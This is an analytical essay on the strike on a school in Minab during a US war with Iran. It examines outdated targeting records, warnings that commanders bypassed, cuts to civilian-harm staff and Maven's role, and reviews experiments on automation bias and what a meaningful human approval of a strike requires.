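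A link between the two systems might have saved the school, but only if somebody had read the note and acted on it. The analyst could also have told the office responsible for the record, if it was clear which office that was. The Washington Post's source thought it was probably either DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. It is unclear from the available accounts whether the analyst tried to contact either.

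The record may also have been a low priority. DIA had long paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles or to China and North Korea, according to The New York Times. Once Trump made the navy a main target, planners suddenly needed records that had not seemed urgent.

Old photographs do not fully explain the error. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the entrances and the playground were visible. If the date is right, either nobody looked closely at the image or somebody trusted the existing description over it. The seven-year figure could also come from confusing the date of the imagery with the date of the analyst's note.

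Reports differ on how the target record described the building. One of The Post's sources said that US officials had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew only of an arms depot in the same area, and couldn't say whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. The Los Angeles Times reported that the entry was for an Iranian naval facility. The New York Times reported that the DIA coding passed to Central Command labelled the school building itself as military.

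A missile that misses a depot calls for a different remedy from one that accurately hits a wrongly listed school. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, the UN mission rejected the possibility that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the neighbouring base. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The missiles were aimed at the building, but this does not show that anyone involved knew it was a school. The evidence so far suggests that the target record was wrong, as it was in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

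### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The 2019 note apparently never reached the commanders, but other warnings did. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets. Two sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

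If the sources are right, the commanders knew that the list probably contained errors, although they did not know about the school. They accepted the risk of using old intelligence without finding out which buildings were affected. This is a more serious failing than missing a note in an unlinked tool, because they could have ordered more checks or removed the doubtful targets.

If most of the Iranian records were old, an alert about age would have appeared on many of them and would not have singled out the school. Analysts also could not update every record before the strikes began. But commanders could have attacked the targets with recent evidence first and left fixed targets with old records, such as naval buildings, until somebody had looked at new images. They would have lost some surprise, since the Iranians could have moved people and equipment out of the buildings.

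In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers were also supposed to make a final check that the targets were legitimate, according to the former officers quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor. A reviewer without older images for comparison would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The Los Angeles Times reported that Central Command did review targets before the campaign, but the newspaper could not establish whether Central Command had used the optional vetting process.

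### Cuts to the civilian-harm staff

People whose job is to prevent civilian deaths could have provided another check. According to Bloomberg's September 2026 account of the unreleased review, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 across the department. Erfan (2026) summarises that account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a strongly anti-Trump newsletter. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. EconoTimes, which also summarises Bloomberg's report, adds that decisions about the team's role helped keep it out of the process.

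The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created in late 2022 at the direction of Congress, had been updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals, churches and mosques. That work stopped when Hegseth shrank the office, according to Wes Bryant, who had led its assessments of civilian harm and is one of the few insiders to speak on the record. According to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the centre also scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

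A good no-strike list is valuable because different people can compile it from different sources. If the school had been on it, the two databases would have contradicted each other, and somebody would have had to check which was right. But Bryant also told the Associated Press that the list was already known to be out of date while he worked there, so keeping the whole staff would not have guaranteed that it included this school.

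The size of the team affects how much it can check in time. If searching public maps and listings takes ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. Ten people could finish in a little over two eight-hour days, while one person would need about four working weeks. The search might well have found the school, since Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings.

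### Whether AI contributed

Semafor's March article argues that people were to blame. Its sources, nearly all unnamed, were former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. According to the article, AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the existing human-run system. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound had probably been on a list for years. Officials briefed on the preliminary investigation likewise told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

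Bloomberg's account, published six months later, draws on people involved in the internal review. They also described outdated records but named overreliance on AI as a further cause. The school site was among the places Maven recommended attacking on the first day, and some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Erfan, some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

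In both accounts, people left a wrong entry in the database, and the accounts differ mainly on why nobody caught it afterwards. Bloomberg's sources were probably better placed to know why, because the investigators had interviewed those involved by September. But Bloomberg's sources are also anonymous, and neither summary gives the number of staff who trusted Maven too much or explains what those staff would otherwise have checked.

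Semafor's claim that AI would have avoided the error is plausible for software that compares old and new images or searches public maps, but not for a system that ranks the entries in MIDB. Semafor's sources also said that reviewers would send a target for computer-vision analysis once they had noticed an anomaly. If so, the software best suited to detecting the change would not have analyzed the school unless a person already suspected a problem. A person with a search engine could also have found the school, though software could run the same search on 1,000 targets much faster.

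Bloomberg's account also omits what people did during the hours that target lists reportedly used to take, and the other published accounts don't cover it either. If analysts spent some of that time looking at recent pictures, the faster process removed a check, whether or not anyone intended this, but it removed no safeguard if they were only copying coordinates from one program to another.

In Bloomberg's account, staff who expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence appear to have had no warning, but CNN's sources described alerts that commanders bypassed. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were in another program, reached only senior officers, or covered the age of the intelligence but not contradictions in it. In any of these cases, a junior officer could have taken the lack of an alert on screen as a sign that somebody had checked the record.

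The Belgrade bombing shows that old data can lead a military to hit the wrong building even without AI. Afterwards, the CIA director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". This precedent makes it hard to call AI the origin of the error at Minab. AI could still have made the error more dangerous, because it allowed a command to prepare far more targets than its analysts could recheck. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but amplifies existing failures.

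This is the most convincing explanation given the current evidence, but it does not excuse the commanders who, according to CNN's sources, bypassed the warnings about old intelligence and approved the strikes.

### Palantir's reply and the checks it added

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its claim about the data is reasonable, since military and intelligence agencies write the records. Whether Maven should have identified deficiencies depends on what the Pentagon ordered and what it told users to expect. If the contract did not include such a check, Maven may have met its requirements, but then somebody should have told the staff at Central Command that the software did not check for stale records.

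After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They search for facts that would rule the target out, and flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan sees this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The new functions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they don't show that anybody had asked for one before the war, or that Palantir had refused to build it. Companies often add safeguards after accidents that weren't their fault.

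The functions will find no inconsistency if they can read only the old MIDB entry and documents based on it. To find one, they would need access to recent images, public maps or the tool that held the 2019 note. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could pick out sites for people to review.

No published test shows how often the new functions catch a wrong record. The Pentagon could test them on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, mixed with 1,000 others, to see whether they flag the school and how many valid targets they also flag. False alarms matter because commanders had reportedly already bypassed one set of warnings, and would be likely to bypass another if it flagged half the targets on the list.

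## Over-trust and under-trust in machine advice

People who review a machine's proposals can trust them too much, which is called automation bias, or reject outputs they had good reason to accept, which is called algorithm aversion. In legal and ethical writing on military AI, the main concern is automation bias. Experiments with soldiers and cadets have more often found reluctance to follow the machine, although that finding depends partly on how the researchers counted.

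### What counts as trusting too much

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a standard definition of automation bias that covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows the machine when it is wrong. For example, an analyst might forward a picture of a crane lorry labelled "launcher" although the hook is visible. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. This may have happened to the staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data before the Minab strike. Omission errors are harder to notice because the screen shows no sign of a problem.

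In algorithm aversion, a person overrules or ignores a machine that is right. An analyst might disregard every box the software draws because it once mistook a cloud for a bus, even though it now makes fewer mistakes than he does.

A single bad result does not prove that someone trusted a program too much or too little. Suppose a program reports 100 vehicles and labels 98 of them correctly. One analyst compares each picture with its label but accepts the two wrong labels because the images are blurred. Her trust is justified, and she is unlucky. A colleague who accepts all 100 labels without looking at the pictures makes the same two errors, but he trusts the program too much. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to know how accurate the program is in those conditions, what its users knew about its accuracy, and what else they could have checked.

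Personnel may also follow a machine because they are ordered to, rather than because they trust it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. Israeli intelligence officers described this situation when they told +972 Magazine that they had in effect to treat Lavender's output as an order. An analyst in that position may already think the list is full of mistakes, so teaching her to be more sceptical would achieve little unless somebody also changed the order.

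### The Patriot and the Vincennes

The fatal Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 often serve as examples of these errors. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), their causes included failures in the missile system's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which helps tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The accidents look like commission errors because the software made the first mistake and people did not correct it.

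But Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice in the organisation favoured the automated settings. A crew member who leaves the system on its usual setting and has seconds to react may never form an opinion about a particular radar track. Some of the crews' apparent over-trust therefore came from a decision by the people who set the routine. Retraining the crews would have helped only if the army had also changed that routine.

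Kahn and colleagues use the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of under-trust. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This fits poorly with Jeffrey Ding's more detailed account, in which crew members misread the airliner's altitude data and may also have looked up another aircraft by mistake.

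People who misread a number or look up the wrong aircraft have not stopped trusting the machine, and may well believe they are following it. If Ding is right, the problem aboard the Vincennes was mainly that people misread correct data, and a clearer display would have helped more than greater trust in Aegis.

Both crews were under stress, but one trusted the machine too much and the other too little. Bode, citing a review of research on automation, writes that people defer to machines more under the kind of pressure typical of war. The Vincennes case suggests that they don't always. Two accidents can't show how common either error is, so researchers have turned to experiments.

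### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used a guide to features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they were told whether they were right.

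In the ten test rounds that followed, participants had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft that the researchers had partly hidden. After each answer, an adviser usually gave its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

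Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% among people with the lowest scores to a peak of 25% among those with a modest background, then fell to 16% among those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

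However, the curve measures reliance rather than over-reliance, because it counts participants who corrected a mistake on the AI's advice the same as those who abandoned a right answer. The 16% is also lower than the rate among people who knew least about AI, whom the theory describes as averse to it. Taken alone, the 16% could mean that experts judge the advice well or that they are too stubborn to take it.

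Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at those who, on the AI's advice, either corrected a wrong answer or gave up a right one. Among people with little background in AI, about half of these changes were corrections, and the share rose to nearly 70% among people with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people decide when to follow its advice, at least if they are unsure of themselves. However, there were few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

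Participants' own ability also affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This is sensible, since people who are bad at a task have more to gain from help. An army therefore can't judge over-trust from how often its analysts accept a program's suggestions unless it knows how well they perform without the program.

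### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Cadets refused correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but no less prone to algorithm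 aversion.

The trial counts cast doubt on the second half of that conclusion. Four of the experiment's nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people doing five easy rounds each should produce about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 trials with AI advice, and 236 cadets should produce about 524. Both figures are close to the totals that Kahn and colleagues used, so those totals appear to include every easy trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice was right and whether or not the participant already agreed with it.

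About half of those trials should have had wrong advice. Halving the totals roughly doubles the rates of automation bias, to 7.8% for cadets and 18.0% for the public, close to the model's estimates. The two pairs of published figures therefore differ mainly in their denominators, and the adjustments changed very little.

The same halving makes the refusal rates look oddly high. If the public received correct advice in about 796 trials, the 718 counted as refusals are 90% of them. For cadets, the rate is 89% (229 of about 258). The researchers probably counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Someone who had correctly answered "enemy", and whom the AI then told "enemy", had nothing to change and so would have counted as refusing correct advice.

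Kahn and colleagues do not report how often participants were right before the advice, but their practice scores are a rough guide. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%. The table shows what would follow if each group had done as well in the easy test rounds as it did in practice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with wrong AI advice | 796 | 258 |
| First answer was right | 414 | 199 |
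| Gave up the right answer | 143 (35%) | 20 (10%) |
| Trials with correct AI advice | 796 | 258 |
| First answer was wrong | 382 | 59 |
| Kept the wrong answer | 304 (80%) | 30 (51%) |

On these figures, cadets gave up fewer right answers than the public and accepted correct advice more readily when they needed it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the practice rounds had no time limit, and the cadets may have done worse with one. But if cadets started with more right answers than the public, as seems likely, they also refused useful advice less often. Kahn and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing separate results for people who were right at first and those who were wrong.

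Kahn and colleagues' broader finding, that people refuse good advice more often than they accept bad advice, still holds after this correction. But it may have little to do with algorithms, because cadets changed their answers at almost the same rate whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI. That looks more like a general reluctance to change one's mind. The researchers note that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

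### Whether the cadets' training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their own model gives the idea little support, because neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, people with more of it would probably have made fewer of these errors.

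The groups also differed in other ways. The public survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadets' survey, and many people became familiar with chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the task itself, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice could easily have changed. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

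Motivation could explain much of the apparent automation bias. With two possible answers, guessing gives a score of 50%, so the public's 52% during practice suggests that many participants either could not do the task or did not try. Someone guessing has no good reason to defend an answer, and may reasonably prefer the answer of a program described as extensively tested. It is harsh to count this as automation bias, particularly as nobody told participants how often the program was right.

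The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training, which was all they could learn about it. Among the young public sample, the description made almost no difference. This is the study's best evidence that the cadets' trust was better judged, because it shows that they used information about reliability and did not simply refuse to change their answers.

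The cadets were also more cautious about AI than the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree. Yet the cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to see many useful applications for it, so their caution did not come from a general dislike of it.

The experiment has limits that matter a good deal for targeting. It could not detect omission errors, because participants could not revise an answer when the adviser was silent. No participant was tired, under fire or responsible for a death. The survey took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, while an analyst may look at the same program's output for months. The results are encouraging about young officers' judgement in a short test, but they do not show how the same officers would behave at the end of a night shift.

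### Soldiers deciding on strikes

Two Israeli experiments came closer to real targeting decisions. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports that they used a replica of a military targeting system. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky helped conduct. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI decision-support system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he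 warns against reading too much into a single study.

These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a colleague's. They are weaker evidence on whether soldiers trust the machine too much. Suppose participants approve 80% of proposals from human analysts and 70% of those from software, but only half of the proposals from each source deserve approval. The participants would favour the human analysts and still over-trust both sources. To measure over-trust, researchers need to know which proposals are wrong and how often people accept them.

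The disappearance of the gap can also be read in two ways. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations, which is good if participants used the extra detail to separate sound proposals from weak ones. But an explanation can also make a weak proposal more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

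These experiments and the reports of 20-second reviews of Lavender's output can both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. A soldier in an experiment has time to think and probably knows that researchers will study the answer. An officer whose superiors are shouting for more targets doesn't have that time or the same reason to be careful, and may approve quickly without trusting the software.

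An Australian experiment found that machine advice can also make no detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films of a person approaching friendly soldiers. The cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon and were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and the researchers made some of these labels wrong.

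What the person was carrying affected the cadets' decisions in most versions of the test, but the labels had no statistically significant effect, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw, perhaps because the instructions had warned them that the labels could be inaccurate. The sample was so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. The cadets could also easily ignore the labels, since they could see for themselves whether someone was aiming a rifle. A reviewer with only a name and a score from phone data has no such view of the target, so the cadets' independence from the labels may not carry over to that kind of work.

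### Reliable systems are harder to doubt

Senior officers say their trust depends heavily on how well a system works. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each rated their trust in imagined military AI technologies whose purpose, precision, human control, effects on casualties and legal oversight varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous.

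Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell to an average of 0.47 for systems that caused the most of them. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that the officers have demanding standards. One respondent wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," and another wanted accuracy above 95% from strike systems without a human to hold accountable.

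But the survey asked officers about hypothetical systems, and they never had to accept or reject a machine's advice. An officer can hold strict views on accuracy and still miss a wrong label on a busy day. An officer who wants 95% accuracy also needs to know the system's actual accuracy, and the public figures for Maven are old. Without a current figure, the officer may have to rely on a general impression that the system usually works.

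Kahn and colleagues quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because occasional mistakes keep users checking, while someone who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to inspect the next one closely.

A more accurate program can be safer even if people review its proposals less carefully. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 70 of them, so 30 get through. Developers then improve the program until only 20 are wrong, but the reviewers relax and catch just six, so 14 get through instead of 30. But a commander who assumed that reviewers still caught 70% of the errors would expect only six to get through, and might therefore approve riskier attacks.

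Lyell and Coiera (2017) report in the abstract of *Automation bias and verification complexity* that automation bias also appeared when people had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the machine's answer was hard to check. Reviewing a proposed target is much like diagnosis, especially when the evidence is spread across several databases. Lyell and Coiera also warn that few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the evidence is weaker than its frequent citation suggests.

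### Training as a remedy

Training is the usual proposal for reducing both errors. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw on accidents in air defence, aviation and driving to recommend it along with better design and organisational processes. A 2012 review of medical software by Kate Goddard and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Ethics and Psychology (2026), also lists training as a way to reduce automation bias. Its other measures include emphasising users' accountability, showing updated confidence levels, and giving people information instead of a recommendation.

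*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which people using prescribing software made commission errors, by acting on incorrect alerts, and omission errors, by missing dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert. Correct alerts greatly reduced mistakes. The article concludes that the remedies tested so far, including those meant to make users verify the software's advice, have had little success.

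Warning people about a system's errors may change what they look at without making them better judges. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, studied people who used an AI system to select job candidates. In one task, participants told about system errors spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, while the control group spent 48 seconds. But they spent only about half as long as the control group on the pages one step above. Participants told that they were responsible for the decision spent an average of 55 seconds on the detailed pages. Each group had only about 30 people, whose times varied widely, so these averages are rough.

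A general warning that AI makes mistakes can also make people trust it too little, because it doesn't teach them when to expect those mistakes. The Australian cadets knew that the labels might be wrong, and the labels had no detectable influence on them. This protected the cadets from the wrong labels, but they also lost any help the right ones could have given.

Practice with feedback looks more promising, although none of these experiments tested it directly. Instructors could show trainees right proposals, wrong proposals and images in which the software had missed something, and tell them the correct answer after each decision. They would need separate scores for accepting wrong proposals, refusing right ones and overlooking objects the software missed. With a single accuracy score, they could fail to notice a trainee who accepts every proposal, particularly if most proposals are right.

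An academy could test this training by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its cadets and comparing the two halves a few months later. That would avoid the main weakness of the West Point comparison, whose cadets differed from the public in much more than their training. The exercise would also have to use the version of the software that units have. An analyst who learned in spring that a program mistakes cranes for launchers may still be rejecting its launcher identifications in autumn, after an update has fixed that fault and introduced a different one.

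## What a human approval requires, and who answers for it

Human approval of every strike, which defenders of AI in targeting usually cite in answer to criticism, works as a check only if the person has information independent of the machine's proposal, enough time to examine it, the competence to judge it and the real power to refuse. Training is of little use to a reviewer who has ten seconds per proposal or sees only the evidence the software has already used.

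An army can truthfully say that a human approved every target whether the reviewer rejects most of the wrong ones or very few. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. One reviewer approves 98% of the valid targets and 95% of the wrong ones, so she passes 977, of which 95 are wrong. Her review lowers the share of wrong targets only from 10% to 9.7%. A second reviewer also approves 98% of the valid targets but only 20% of the wrong ones, so he passes 902, of which 20 are wrong, or 2.2%.

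### Fast signatures, false files and punished refusals

An officer who approves a strike in ten seconds has often checked nothing, though ten seconds may be enough when live video shows rockets leaving a launcher. Other proposals consist of a name with a score from phone data. One officer described 20-second reviews of such proposals from Lavender, and nobody could read the underlying files in that time. Responsible Statecraft calls this kind of approval "a veneer of authorization".

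More review time doesn't help if the file is wrong. A military lawyer might spend two hours on the file of a school that is still listed as a naval store, and approve it because every document repeats the same outdated entry. She would have time, competence and authority, but no independent information. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab school strike, makes the same point about lawyers in the US targeting process. A legal review based on the outdated classification would not have revealed the error.

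A source counts as independent here if it would probably have shown something different had the proposal been wrong. A new satellite photograph of the school meets that test because it would show a playground, but a second database that copies its entries from the first does not.

The power to refuse is harder to see from outside. If a captain sends back 30 proposals in a week because the images are too old, his commander might move him to another post and tell his successor that the unit has fallen behind. The successor would have the same files, hours and training, but her approvals would be a much weaker check because she has learned that refusing targets could get her moved too. Small obstacles can have a similar effect. If approving a target takes one click and refusing it takes a two-page explanation, tired people will approve more of the doubtful ones.

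Competence includes knowing what the software does not check. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about the Minab site. Anyone who believed it would could have in good conscience skipped checking whether the intelligence was current, even if they knew the law or the region well.

### Twenty people and a thousand targets

In exercises with Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting with about 20 people. Probasco's study compares its performance with that of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks in the war with Iran. He said the systems had cut targeting timelines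 "from days into seconds".

A page later, Stanley says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably describe different steps. Software may take seconds to match a target with an available weapon, while staff take hours to agree on a plan. Neither figure shows how long anyone spent checking that the record identified the target correctly.

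If 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, they have 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, between them for that check. For 1,000 targets, roughly the number that US forces struck on the first day in Iran, that is 14.4 minutes each. A ten-minute search of public maps and business listings would leave 4.4 minutes for the satellite images, the intelligence reports and the estimate of civilian harm.

This is also a generous assumption, because it lets all 20 people do the same job. If four of them are lawyers and every target needs legal advice, each target gets 2.9 minutes of a lawyer's time. One commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets in a shift would have 43 seconds for each. Adding analysts wouldn't change that, so a staff can speed up every earlier step and still leave targets waiting for the commander's approval.

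By the same arithmetic, the 2,000 people of the older cell would have had 24 working hours per target, though they would not have spent most of that time on verification. Stanley describes analysts working with slides, fragmented systems and eight disconnected screens in the years before Maven matured. Software that removes this labour could give reviewers more time, provided the command keeps the staff and the number of targets steady. Reviewers lose that extra time if the command cuts the staff a hundredfold and also asks for more targets.

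The first day of a war is also an extreme case. Even if US forces struck all 13,000 targets within five weeks, they would have averaged about 370 a day, and the same 20 reviewers would have had about 39 minutes for each.

### Targets reviewed years in advance

The 14.4 minutes would be misleading if the reviewers were building on earlier work. Armed forces list fixed targets, such as airfields, bridges and naval bases, long before a war. Semafor's sources said that the Minab compound had probably been on such a list for years. On this view, 1,000 strikes in a day show how quickly a military can carry out decisions, most of which people had already had ample time to consider.

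Earlier work can save a lot of time. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 targets have reliable files and that a reviewer needs five minutes to compare a new image of each with the old one. That takes 4,000 minutes and leaves 10,400 for the other 200 targets, or 52 minutes each. A command that divided its time this way could review a large first-day list reasonably well with 20 people.

But the saving depends on those five minutes. An office or a storehouse can easily become a clinic, though a runway rarely turns into anything else. At Minab, people had prepared the target well ahead, and their work was out of date. An old approval can make matters worse, because a lawyer who sees that a colleague cleared the building years ago has one more reason to sign.

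No one can have reviewed a launcher in advance if it first appears on the day of the strike, either. According to Semafor's sources, the US military used AI in Iran mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The reply therefore applies best to fixed sites, for which the military needed AI least.

### The hearing of September 2026 and the case for the existing process

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This was almost certainly the hearing described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives.

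It called Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, who researches applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented Central Command or a company that supplies it, so the members did not hear from the people who run the process.

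Klasing's and Brown's organisations had already set out their positions. Human Rights Watch's briefing for UN talks in June, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), described more than a decade of work on the dangers of removing meaningful human control from decisions to use force. Amnesty had signed a joint statement that the commission took into its record. More than 200 groups and individuals backed the statement, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). They argued that keeping a "human in the loop" cannot prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting and may become a way of "rubber-stamping" it.

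Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. This demand goes further than the complaint about rubber-stamping requires. If reviewers have too little time, a commander could keep the software and add reviewers or attack fewer targets. The signatories could fairly reply that armed forces buy these systems to avoid adding people. Stanley contrasts the war in Iran with those in Iraq and Afghanistan, where larger operations needed larger staffs.

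Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel writing in a personal capacity, rejects the claim that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He writes that software sorts and ranks information, but analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review the proposal and a commander decides. The Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, gives commanders final authority over which targets to approve and how much risk to accept.

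Fecteau is right that people have kept the formal authority, which matters because a commander who has it can slow the process down. But the dispute is mostly about how well people can decide, and a manual shows only who should. He partly concedes this at the end of his article, where he warns that AI recommendations can encourage people to confirm the software's logic rather than challenge it.

His account of Minab also shows how little a formal review may establish. He writes that people validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews, and he attributes the failure to flawed intelligence and the fog of war. Either the reviewers looked at recent images of a building with a playground and approved it as a military target, or they looked only at old images and repeated the mistake in the record.

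### The legal duties behind an approval

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires the person who approves an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. Those who plan or decide on an attack must call it off if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The United States has not joined the protocol, but according to Just Security, these rules are customary law, which binds the country anyway.

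Article 52 also requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not helping the enemy's military action. The presumption has no effect when the record lists the school as a naval building, because the reviewer then has no doubt.

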